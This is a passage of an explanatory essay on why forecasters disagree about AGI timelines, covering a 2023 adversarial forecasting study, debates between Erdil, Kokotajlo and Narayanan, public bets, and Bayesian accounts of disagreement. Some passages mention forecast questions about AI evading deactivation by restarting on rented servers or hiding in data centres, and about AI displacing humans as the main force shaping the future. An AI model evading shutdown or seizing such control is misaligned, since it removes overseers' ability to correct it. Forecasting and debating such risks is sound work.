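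The two groups also trusted different people. For 2030, the sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried, while the worried group's was whether AI safety researchers would become less worried. The median sceptic would learn nothing from AI safety researchers changing their minds. All of this fits a difference in worldview, but the study's researchers mostly inferred that difference from what people wrote about AI and didn't test whether the same people also reason differently about other subjects.

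### What the study shows about timelines

The groups agreed about some AI abilities and not others:

| Event by 2030 | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI can reliably write 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 65% | 70% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous open mathematics problems | 10% | 20% |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% |
| An AI-controlled robot assembles a detailed model car from instructions | 20% | 5% |
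| AI alone writes five published review articles and five top-ten apps | 20% | 5% |
| AI writes and releases better AI software without being asked | 10% | 2% |

The sceptics were slightly more optimistic than the worried group about coding and twice as optimistic about mathematics, but much more doubtful about AI working alone or handling physical objects. People still disagree along roughly these lines about benchmarks and real work.

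The groups also agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive this century. Rosenberg and colleagues defined it as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, which is close to many definitions of AGI. The median sceptic put the chance of such AI by 2100 at 90%, and the median worried participant put it at 88%.

The two groups disagreed sharply about what would follow. The worried group gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Every sceptic gave this a lower chance than any worried participant did. The worried group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

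The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay after powerful AI:

- The last few per cent of tasks could take very long to automate, as with self-driving cars, and might include some of the most important ones.
- AI needs physical abilities to gain control of resources, and robots may lag far behind software.
- AI might run out of useful training data. Two sceptics said they would change their views if AI could learn from sensory experience as people do.
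- People might decide not to use powerful AI widely, or it might cost too much. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop it by 2100 without deploying it widely, compared with 4% in the worried group.

Two people can agree on the chance of AGI by a given year and still disagree by four centuries about when AI will take over from humans. In a debate about "timelines", they might not notice which of the two dates they are arguing about.

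Disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive by 2100 explains almost none of the gap between the two groups' risk forecasts. If a catastrophe requires powerful AI, dividing each group's final risk forecast by its probability of powerful AI gives roughly the risk once such AI exists, which is about 23% for the worried group and 0.13% for the sceptics. These figures are nearly as far apart as the original forecasts. But they don't show when in the century each group expected powerful AI. A sceptic who expects it in 2090 is considering only ten years in which a catastrophe could happen by 2100, compared with 65 years for someone who expects it in 2035.

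Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes. It included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and very low human well-being caused by AI. They present the results as evidence that the groups come closer over longer periods:

| Outcome | Worried group | Sceptics | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 20 points | 167 |
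| Any of the wider bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27 points | 4.6 |
| Any of the wider bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 points | 1.3 |

Between the first row and the last, widening the set of outcomes makes the ratio between the forecasts much smaller but increases the gap in percentage points. Extending the period then reduces both. Timing is therefore an important part of the disagreement about bad outcomes in general. For extinction, the sceptics' doubts about whether AI would want to kill everyone or be able to probably matter more than timing.

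### Limits of the study and what can be judged now

A sample of 22 people is too small to rank most of the questions reliably. When Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly redrew samples from their participants, only a few questions consistently ranked near the top. For the sceptics, the order of most of the lower-ranked questions was largely noise. The 121 pairs don't add much certainty, because each person appears in 11 of them. Nobody knows how well people forecast events decades away, let alone how they would revise those forecasts after some other event.

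The wording of the best crux is also ambiguous. "Evade being deactivated" could mean only that an AI restarts itself on rented servers, or that it breaks into secure data centres and hides there, which is far harder.

The forecasts also date from spring 2023, before reasoning models and before AI agents that could work for hours on a software project. The participants might give very different answers today. Most of the questions run until 2030, so a "yes" can come early but a "no" can't be final yet. Evidence from 2026 already bears on several of them:

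- **Reliable code.** The AI agents that ported Bun handled a project far larger than 10,000 lines. Whether AI can do this reliably and without bugs is much less clear, since maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed automated tests.
- **AI that writes AI.** Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but it does so because people ask it to. The question requires an AI to write and release better AI software unprompted, so this doesn't count.
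- **Sudden gains in efficiency.** Epoch AI estimates that the price of a fixed level of ability falls by 5–10 times a year. At that rate a 100-fold fall takes two to three years, so the usual trend is nowhere near a 100-fold fall in a month.
- **A collapse in investment.** One question was whether corporate investment in AI would fall to a quarter of its 2021 level or lower. The sceptics gave this a 5% chance and the worried group 12%. Anthropic's commitments alone suggest that investment is heading the other way, though a crash before 2030 is still possible.

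A question that hardly affects forecasts of extinction can still be a strong crux in a debate about AGI dates. In the 2023 study, the median worried participant put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if AI solved one of the famous open problems in mathematics and about 24% if it didn't, and the median sceptic's estimate would hardly have changed. Yet in 2026, progress in mathematics was the main reason Patel brought his forecast for superintelligence forward.

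For the same reason, the finding that the best question closed only about 5% of the gap may not apply to timelines. If one forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 20% chance and another gives it 70%, both have plenty of room to move, unlike a sceptic at 0.1%. Questions that resolve by 2030 would also cover about half of the period they disagree about, instead of the first few years of a century. A collaboration on timelines could reuse the institute's method with a date for AGI as the main question. It would have to work quickly, because outside events can shift forecasts during the study, as they did within eight weeks in 2023.

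## Public debates, joint statements and bets

Most arguments about AGI dates take place on podcasts and blogs, without the agreed rules of an adversarial collaboration. But the same few people keep taking part. Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo discussed the question in November 2023 and again in November 2026, so we can see whether either changed his view.

### Three forecasts in 2023

Ajeya Cotra joined Erdil and Kokotajlo in the 2023 discussion, a written dialogue on the forum LessWrong. One question they discussed was when an AI system would be able to do any job that a person could in principle do remotely. Erdil said about 40 years. In a 2025 conversation published by Epoch AI, he recalled that Cotra's timeline was about a third as long as his and Kokotajlo's about a tenth.

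Erdil's shorter-range predictions were too cautious. He had expected AI to take roughly twice as long as it did to approach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He had also thought that in ten years the leading AI companies might earn $30–100 billion a year. By 2025 he expected them to reach that range in 2028 or 2029, which was still too late, since Anthropic alone took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

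Both AI revenue and AI's mathematical ability surprised Erdil, but he gave more weight to revenue. He regarded it as a more objective measure, and thought mathematical ability had little to do with how much of the economy AI could automate. By the time of the 2025 conversation, he had cut his estimate from 40 years to 30.

### Erdil and Barnett on agency

Erdil had that conversation with Matthew Barnett, then a colleague at Epoch AI. They compared forecasts of when the economy would grow more than 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median was about 35 years, and Barnett's was 10 to 15. For growth of 30% a year, Barnett's median was 20 years or slightly more, because he was only 70–80% sure that AI as good as people at everything would make the economy grow that fast.

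They agreed that AI would transform the economy mainly by doing a huge amount of ordinary work, and that brilliant AI scientists would matter less. Both dates therefore depended on when AI would become good at ordinary work. They disagreed about how hard that is, and in particular about agency, the ability to carry out a simple plan competently and adapt it when circumstances change. Erdil's argument for a long wait went like this:

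1. Evolution has had a very long time to improve the abilities that nearly everyone needs, such as handling objects and getting everyday things done.
2. People differ little in these abilities, and engineers should expect to find them hard to match. Chess is the opposite case. Taking chess programs from the level of a club player to that of a world champion took about 100,000 times as much computing. Human brains don't differ in size or energy use by anything like that much, so evolution can't have done much to improve chess.
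3. In five years, models had gone from hopeless to excellent at competitive programming, but had improved much less at agency. Claude needed about 72 hours to get out of a cave in a Pokémon game, although it had read countless guides to the game.
4. With no clear trend in agency to extrapolate, it could take decades.

Barnett had seen similar failures. OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, would get stuck in a loop on a page, even though a language model could have explained how to leave it. But he pointed out that AI had progressed quickly in games, language and mathematics once researchers found a method that scaled in each, and he thought agency might be next. Erdil answered that computing power had grown about a billionfold over the decade in which that progress happened, and couldn't keep growing at that rate.

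The second step is weaker than it looks, because nearly everyone can hold a fluent conversation, yet language models learned to do so before they could do much mathematics. Erdil called the rule a tendency with counterexamples. The evidence since 2025 is also mixed. The AI agents in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations handled nearly every technical fault, which is a large advance on getting stuck in a cave. But they persisted with failed approaches, which is the kind of weakness Erdil had in mind.

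Barnett also asked Erdil why he didn't "update all the way" if every change to his forecast had brought the date closer, since changes to a forecast shouldn't be predictable. Erdil replied that he hadn't changed his forecast often enough to show a bias. He has since moved the date closer again, which makes Barnett's question harder to dismiss.

### Kokotajlo and Narayanan look for a disagreement

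Kokotajlo has had a similar series of exchanges with Arvind Narayanan. They appeared together on a podcast meant to find common ground, Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024), and debated in June 2025 in Bankless' *Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?* (2025).

Narayanan began by predicting that the world in 2027 would look more or less as it did in 2025, and Kokotajlo agreed. In *AI 2027*, AI advances rapidly inside the companies building it during 2027, but the economy doesn't change dramatically until 2028. An ordinary-looking economy in 2027 therefore won't show which of them is right, though people will probably cite it as evidence.

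Kokotajlo and Narayanan disagreed mainly about what happens once AI is as good as the best people. Kokotajlo thought that large numbers of superintelligent AIs could fully automate the economy in about a year. Narayanan expected change to take decades and rejected the idea of superintelligence that Kokotajlo's forecast relied on. He said that computers can be vastly better than people at chess because people are limited by how much they can calculate. He argued that most work is more like writing, where people disagree about what is good, nobody can make a text endlessly more persuasive, and new knowledge often has to come from slow experiments.

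Kokotajlo replied that AI would count as superintelligent if it were even slightly better than the best people at every important cognitive task. Narayanan then asked why slightly better AI would speed everything up so much.

Kokotajlo's team had estimated a 25-fold speed-up for AI research, partly by asking researchers how much slower they would work with less computing power. AIs doing research 30 times as fast as humans on the same chips would have a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of thought. If that cut their progress per hour of thought to a third, for example, they would still work ten times as fast overall. For other fields, Kokotajlo started from the gap between good professionals and the best in the world, who may need only a quarter of the time. He argued that it would be a strange coincidence if the limit of what is possible lay just above the best person who has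 lived so far.

That is a good argument that some improvement on the best people is possible, but it doesn't show how much. Kokotajlo's figure of a further threefold or fivefold gain was a guess. The argument also applies best to work where people can measure speed, such as building rockets, and applies less well to work like writing, which was Narayanan's example.

### The joint article

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, held a workshop attended by Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027*, Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor, and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini. They spent two days looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, and to their surprise they failed. Carlini then drafted an article with the authors from both camps, which Asterisk published that November. Its main dated predictions are still open:

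| Shared prediction | Date | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system may outscore human experts on every benchmark in the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 technical reports | 2027 or 2028 | Not due, but models have come close to the top on several hard tests |
| People still do most jobs, and AI can't independently discover new science | Early 2029 | Not due, though AI's results in mathematics put the second half in doubt |
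| Strong AGI has probably not arrived | Before 2029 | Not due, but the *AI 2027* side has moved away from it |
| AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably, or to work where errors are intolerable | End of 2029 | Not due |

The predictions in the first and last rows are only that something is possible or wouldn't be surprising. Almost no result could prove such a prediction wrong, and two people could sign it while giving the event very different probabilities. That wording probably accounts for part of the unexpected agreement.

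Both sides used "strong AGI" to mean AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can develop it inside a laboratory, because it needs feedback from the real world, which limits the pace. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. *AI 2027*, by contrast, predicts that the pace will jump once AI automates AI research. Its authors thought someone would fix failures like the botched flight booking within ten years, and plausibly within five.

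Narayanan and Kapoor said their view would have failed if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade, and that they would be more likely to be wrong if AI learned to improve itself. One reader of the article in Asterisk suggested an earlier test, which is whether AI could learn to book complicated travel from 10 examples or would need 10,000. If 10 were enough, AI would need much less feedback from the real world, and the main thing slowing AI down in Narayanan and Kapoor's account would weaken.

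The agreement on strong AGI lasted less than a year. When the article came out, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Eli Lifland's was 2035. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast a 35–65% chance of TED-AI, a very similar milestone, before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. The two sides, who could not find a strong near-term disagreement in 2025, now have one that should resolve in about two years.

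### Erdil and Kokotajlo in November 2026

On 27 November 2026, Patel published a new conversation between Kokotajlo and Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind. Patel had expected a debate but found that they agreed on a lot.

They disagreed most about a software intelligence explosion. Erdil thought there was a 10–20% chance that within three years the feedback loop would run long enough to produce something like ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo's figure was over 50%. (Patel's written summary gives Erdil "around 20%" before 2029, which is the top of Erdil's range for a slightly shorter period.)

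Kokotajlo reached that figure in steps. He thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. He then expected progress to accelerate, probably by a lot, and remaining weaknesses such as poor sample efficiency to disappear quickly. For the whole sequence to be more likely than not, each step has to be quite likely. To take invented numbers, if full automation by 2029 has an 85% chance and a large acceleration would follow with a 65% chance, the chance of both is 55%. Someone who accepted the first number but gave the second only 20% would get 17%, which is within Erdil's range. Erdil himself placed the disagreement in the second step, saying the evidence didn't justify much confidence that this feedback loop would run for so long.

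Erdil and Kokotajlo both thought the gap between their probabilities was not huge. It matters little for deciding whether governments need a plan, since even Erdil's 10–20% chance of such an upheaval is reason enough to have one. But the gap reflects a larger disagreement about the evidence. Erdil's odds are between 1 to 9 and 1 to 4, and Kokotajlo's are better than 1 to 1, so they differ by at least a factor of four.

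Their dates have also come closer since 2023, but only by one measure:

| | Erdil | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | About 40 years, for AI that can do any remote job | About a tenth of Erdil's |
| 2025 | About 30 years, for the same milestone | 2028 in April and 2030 in November, for strong AGI |
| November 2026 | 2040, for full automation | 2027, for superintelligence |

The gap between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts was about 36 years in 2023 and is about 13 now, but Erdil still expects to wait roughly ten times as long as Kokotajlo does. The rows of the table also use different milestones. Full automation is probably harder than doing any remote job, so Erdil's forecast may have moved further than the table suggests. Kokotajlo has moved his forecast both earlier and later, by a few years each time. Erdil attributes his own changes to events, above all revenue, and gives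 little credit to the debates.

Kokotajlo predicts superintelligence in 2027. Erdil predicts that by then AI will be able to beat any game on Steam and robots will do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. If Erdil's predictions come true, that will be little evidence for one forecaster over the other, because anyone who expects superintelligence in 2027 should expect them too. If superintelligence doesn't arrive in 2027, that would be evidence against Kokotajlo's view, but not conclusive evidence, since he allowed for a delay of a year or two.

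### What a bet adds

A bet needs a precise question and stakes, whereas a podcast guest can say "probably in 2027" without defining the event or losing anything by being wrong. The best-known bet on AI progress is between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI when they agreed to it around the end of 2024.

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage bet on ten tasks from two of Marcus's essays about what AGI should be able to do. If a panel of judges finds that AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

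At those stakes, Brundage breaks even only if his chance of winning is 20,000/22,000, or 91%. "AI will do most of this by 2027" could describe a forecast of 55% or 95%, and the stakes show that Brundage was claiming the upper end of that range. They don't measure his confidence exactly, because he was partly betting to test his stated views publicly. Other forecasters were far less confident that he would win. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed a 17% chance of a Brundage win, which gave his side of the bet an expected loss of about $16,000.

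The tasks explain much of the scepticism. A reader of Marcus and Brundage complained that three of them call for Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries, which is more than most definitions of AGI require. Brundage can't win unless AI does at least one of those three, even if it does all seven of the others. The deadline is 13 months away, and the old Metaculus figure predates nearly all of 2025's and 2026's progress. But much of that progress has been on tasks where a program can check the result, which isn't possible for an Oscar-calibre screenplay.

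A panel may therefore have to settle the bet by subjective judgment, and the loser could reasonably dispute the verdict. Exact numbers avoid this problem. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, the criteria included a robot that unloads a dishwasher without breaking anything, in less than 120% of the average human time, and a score above 80% on every subject in the broad benchmark MMLU. Judges could easily check both, but a model can reach that MMLU score and remain far from AGI, so the bet could have a winner without resolving the bettors' disagreement about AGI.

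The agreed odds also show less than the two bettors' own probabilities. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, one bettor gave a crash about a 25% chance and the other about 4%. Both would expect to profit at any odds between 3 to 1 and 24 to 1, so readers could not have worked out the size of the disagreement from the stakes alone. The bettors published both probabilities, which lets readers score them later. An offer that nobody accepts shows even less. When Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk over his remarks about AGI in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, readers learned how confident the challengers were but nothing new about Musk's odds.

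Long bets give people little reason to think carefully today, because the payment is so far away. The dishwasher offer therefore included an option to split the bet into a series of two-year contracts. Money may also be worth little to the winner of an AGI bet if AGI transforms the economy or kills everyone, and adjusting the stakes for inflation doesn't help. Someone who expects such a transformation might refuse a bet at fair odds for this reason alone, and others would wrongly take the refusal as a lack of confidence.

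The sceptic can solve part of this problem by paying first. Suppose Erdil gives an explosion by the end of 2029 a 15% chance and Kokotajlo gives it 55%. Erdil could pay Kokotajlo $1,000 now, and Kokotajlo would repay a larger sum in 2030 if there had been no explosion. Ignoring interest, Erdil would gain on average from any repayment above $1,176 ($1,000/0.85), and Kokotajlo would gain on average from any repayment below $2,222 ($1,000/0.45), so $1,600 would suit both. Kokotajlo could spend the money while it was still useful, but Erdil would have to trust him to keep $1,600 aside even though Kokotajlo expects the world to change completely.

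## Why the disagreement survives shared evidence

Erdil and Kokotajlo have argued about AGI dates for three years, and each knows roughly what the other thinks and why. According to a theorem in the mathematician Robert Aumann's "Agreeing to Disagree" (1976), two ideally rational people in that position could not still disagree.

### When rational people have to agree

The theorem has two main assumptions:

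- **A common prior.** Before seeing any evidence, both people give the same probability to every way the world might be, including every piece of evidence they might come across.
- **Common knowledge of each other's probabilities.** Each knows the other's current probability for the event, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

Under these conditions the two probabilities must be equal, even if each person has evidence that the other hasn't seen. The proof takes four steps:

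1. Sort the possible worlds into groups, so that person A can't tell apart the worlds within a group. Do the same for person B, whose groups may be different.
2. If A's probability a and B's probability b are common knowledge, there is a set of worlds, M, made up entirely of whole groups of A's and also entirely of whole groups of B's. A's probability is a in every one of A's groups in M, and B's is b in every one of B's.
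3. The average of equal numbers is the same number, so the common prior gives the event probability a within M as a whole.
4. By the same reasoning for B, the common prior gives it probability b. One prior can't give two answers, so a equals b.

People can reach agreement just by exchanging numbers. Suppose A and B both start at 50%. A then sees private evidence that is four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't, and B sees unrelated evidence that is half as likely if it will. A announces 80% and B announces 33%. Each can work out from the other's number how strong the other's evidence is, so both multiply the original odds of 1 by 4 and by ½. This gives odds of 2, or 67%, which is above the midpoint of their announcements. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that repeated announcements like these always end in agreement if the number of possible worlds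 is finite.

AGI forecasters don't share a prior. Weather forecasters see thousands of outcomes, which makes their expectations converge, but nobody has seen AGI arrive. A prior in Aumann's sense also covers what each piece of evidence would mean, so two people who interpret the same benchmark score differently don't share a prior.

Forecasters don't have common knowledge of each other's probabilities, because they publish medians for different milestones and change them between publications. For shared evidence to bring them to agreement, each would also have to be sure that the others reason well and report honestly.

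Secrecy matters less than one might expect. If everyone shared a prior and trusted METR, they could learn most of what they needed from its overall judgement of Anthropic, even with the key evidence redacted. But METR's researchers disagreed even when they had the unredacted data, and Infobae reports that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it.

### Disagreeing with a peer

Philosophers have asked how someone should respond when they learn that an epistemic peer, a person equally well informed and equally good at reasoning, disagrees with them. In "Epistemology of Disagreement" (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each share is $43, and the other calculates $45. If they have been right equally often in the past, both should become much less confident in their own answer.

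Adam Elga reached a similar conclusion that year in "Reflection and Disagreement". Before you compare answers with a peer, you think you are as likely as they are to be wrong if you disagree. He argues that finding out you do disagree gives you no reason to change that estimate, so you should give their view as much weight as your own. If Kokotajlo gives a 55% chance of an intelligence explosion by 2029 and Erdil gives 15%, both might move to about 35%.

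Thomas Kelly objects that this rule ignores the evidence the two people started with. In "Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence" (2010), he argues that a person who reasoned well from that evidence needn't move as far as one who reasoned badly. That seems right, but it is hard to apply, because each will usually think they reasoned well and the other didn't.

Elga noticed that his own rule often has little effect on political and moral disputes. People who disagree about abortion also disagree about many connected questions, so neither side regards the other as a peer on the subject. AGI forecasters are in much the same position. Someone who thinks METR's tests measure the wrong skill will think that people who rely on those tests have misjudged the evidence for years, so both sides can accept Elga's rule without changing their forecasts.

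### How one result can widen the gap

Rational people with different priors can also move further apart when they see the same evidence. In this invented example, forecaster A gives short timelines (say, AGI by 2035) a 50% chance and forecaster B gives them 20%. They then learn that a new model has done very well on a hard benchmark. A thinks this result is four times as likely if timelines are short as if they are long, and B thinks it is only 1.2 times as likely. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by this number, the likelihood ratio:

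| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 20% |
| Starting odds | 1 | 0.25 |
| Likelihood ratio | 4 | 1.2 |
| New odds | 4 | 0.3 |
| New probability | 80% | 23% |

The gap grows from 30 percentage points to 57, although both moved in the same direction and neither made a mistake in the arithmetic.

The two likelihood ratios can come from a single disagreement about whether benchmark skill transfers to real work. Suppose A and B agree that if skill transfers, a score this high is 90% likely under short timelines and 10% likely under long ones. If it doesn't transfer, the score is 50% likely either way. A thinks transfer is 75% likely, which gives the score a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8 under short timelines and 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.2 under long ones, a ratio of 4. B thinks transfer is 11% likely, and the same calculation gives a ratio of 1.2.

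The high score also lowers B's trust in benchmarks. B thought short timelines were unlikely, so the score would be more surprising if benchmark skill transferred than if it didn't. B's probability of transfer therefore falls from 11% to 6%, while A's stays at 75%. A second similar result would widen the gap again, to about 65 points.

Evidence about transfer itself would have the opposite effect. If A and B learned after the first result that benchmark skill does transfer, A would go to 90% and B to 69%, a gap of 21 points. If they learned that it doesn't, both would return to their starting points, 30 points apart.

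In some cases the same evidence should move people in opposite directions. "Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational" (Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp, 2014) shows when this can happen. The paper represents two people's beliefs with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of what influences what, and assumes that both people agree about how the evidence arises. If the network contains only a hypothesis and the evidence, both people must move the same way. But if a third factor also influences the evidence, and they start with different beliefs about it, they can rationally move apart.

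For a benchmark, the third factor could be whether the company trained its model specifically for the test. Suppose that without such training, a perfect score is 80% likely if timelines are short and 20% likely if they are long. With it, the chances are 40% and 60%, because a company whose models aren't improving elsewhere has more reason to focus on the test. If A thinks such training is 10% likely and B thinks it is 90% likely, a perfect score raises A's probability of short timelines from 50% to 76% and lowers B's from 20% to 16%.

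None of this shows that actual forecasters are rational. A forecaster can also choose a low likelihood ratio after seeing an unwelcome result, and an outside observer can't distinguish that from a rational judgment. The best protection is to write down the ratio before seeing the result.

Forecasters differ in how they read benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a start-up that Erdil and Barnett co-founded. Mechanize has longer timelines because it treats benchmarks as a weaker guide to AGI, not only because it expects slower gains on them. But in the forecasts Epoch AI studied, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher scores, so some of the disagreement is about the scores themselves.

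METR's first time-horizon study also divided readers in 2025. Many people took its rising trend line as confirmation that AGI would come within five years. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a post in the newsletter Second Thoughts, cited the same trend as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

### Where different priors come from

Forecasters often start from a reference class, a set of past cases to which they compare AGI. The choice can matter more than anything they do afterwards. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for events that haven't happened yet, illustrates this. After n years without AGI, it puts the chance of at least k more years without it at:

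(n + 1)/(n + k + 1)

Forecasters can use Laplace's rule of succession to estimate the chance of AGI from the number of years without it, but they disagree about when to start counting. A forecaster who starts in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, counts 70 years without AGI and gets a 50% chance of it within another 71. One who starts in 2012, when deep neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, gets a 50% chance within another 15. Their medians are 56 years apart, although they have the same evidence and use the same formula.

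Tom Davidson applied more careful versions of this method for Open Philanthropy in 2021, in "Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines". His estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 ranged from 1% to 18%, depending mainly on what he counted as an attempt to build AGI and when he started counting.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, while Kokotajlo's group extends recent trends in AI itself. Those choices tend to go with other beliefs. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view and that of *AI 2027* as two worldviews, each with assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence that reinforce one another. They think this makes it hard to hold a middle position consistently, and that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about nearly everything.

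The two sides don't even agree on which questions matter most. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor had hardly mentioned AI improving itself. Alexander thinks almost everything depends on whether that happens, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles outside the technology to limit AI either way. They also say that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change people's minds about their view. In Bayesian terms, their likelihood ratio for most news about AI capabilities is close to 1. This is consistent, but it means that the kind of evidence AI companies produce most can hardly count against their view.

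The beliefs that make up a worldview may be less tightly connected than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Patel, for example, changed his mind this autumn about whether AI will soon automate research but kept most of his doubts about how models learn.

Forecasters' jobs and friendships could also affect their forecasts. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the people who most fear an AI catastrophe as a small world. Cotra and Christiano are married. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". One co-author of METR's Anthropic report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its rules so that anyone in that situation must step aside.

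These ties are a reason to give less weight to agreement among this community's forecasts, because friends who read the same arguments may make the same mistakes. The ties don't show that the predicted dates are too early. Selection also affects sceptics. People who think AGI is far away have less reason to spend years forecasting it, and those who do may have a book or newsletter that depends on their position.

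Agreement between one person's methods can also be weaker evidence than it seems. In August, Kokotajlo noted in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that three ways of estimating when the automated coder would arrive had given him almost the same answer, which made him somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the settings for all three. The update acknowledges that he and his colleagues may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

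### Many curves fit, and the answer comes late

Several growth curves can fit the same past data but diverge later. Suppose a forecaster in February 2025 sees a model with a one-hour time horizon and expects the next doubling to take seven months. The horizon must double about 11 times to reach 2,000 hours, or one working year.

| Each doubling takes | First two doublings | Model reaches 2,000 hours |
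|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 13.3 months | February 2029 |
| The same time | 14 months | July 2031 |
| 10% more time than the last | 14.7 months | December 2035 |

After two doublings, the curves are less than a month and a half apart, well within METR's measurement error, but the dates they imply differ by almost seven years.

A forecast can depend heavily on one disputed assumption. According to a critique on Longterm Wiki, changing one setting in the AI Futures Project's model could move its forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The setting controls whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier than the last. The project acknowledged in August that people strongly disagree about this, and it now gives more weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up coding.

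METR's early data also left it unclear whether the time horizon was still doubling every seven months or had begun doubling every three to five. The faster figure rested on only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*. Later models followed the faster trend, but that doesn't show how long it will last. *METR Time Horizons* forecast that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of companies' computing.

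The events that could settle the main question may be years away, and a failed early forecast may be weak evidence about who was right. Christiano gives superintelligence within a year a one-in-three chance if nobody slows development, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). Suppose a sceptic gives it 1%, and a reader trusts both equally. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by November 2027, the reader's trust in Christiano's view should fall only from 50% to 40%. If it has, that trust should rise to 97%. Someone who expects AGI soon can therefore see several forecasts fail and reasonably keep most of their confidence, which will look to a sceptic like a refusal to learn.

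Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 will resolve sooner. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at around 6%. The post gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but said it would have been better to also predict the steps on the way.

### One scorecard read two ways

*AI 2027* predicted steps on the way to AGI, and AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, has graded its predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that quantitative progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario relies most on AI speeding up AI software research, and progress on that measure was only 17% of the predicted pace.

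A supporter could cite the 65% as evidence that the scenario was running a little late, while a critic could cite the 17% as evidence that the mechanism behind the intelligence explosion had barely started.

The 17% figure understates progress because of how the AI Futures Project calculated it. After *AI 2027* was published, METR's 2025 trial found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down. The group explained that it then decided its estimate of the speed-up for early 2025 had been too high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it had expected the speed-up to rise from 1.3 to 1.6 during 2025, and that the speed-up actually rose from 1.05 to 1.35. Both rises are 0.3, but measured from the original starting point of 1.3, the actual rise counts as only 0.05 of the expected 0.3, or 17%.

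So the low score mostly reflects a mistake about where things stood in early 2025 and is weak evidence of how fast they were moving. The mistake still put the scenario behind schedule on the quantity that mattered most.

The 65% also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75%, but seven of those predictions were about computing power. Results also varied widely between categories. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. METR's 80% time horizon was moving at either 104% or 66% of the expected pace, because the graph originally published with the scenario contained an error.

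By August the group had raised its estimate of the overall pace to 70–90%, partly because it dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. Then in November Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI was already speeding up progress by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. That figure covers overall AI progress at one company, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 17%. Even so, the scenario's central mechanism had gone from its worst score to being ahead of schedule within nine months.

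### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

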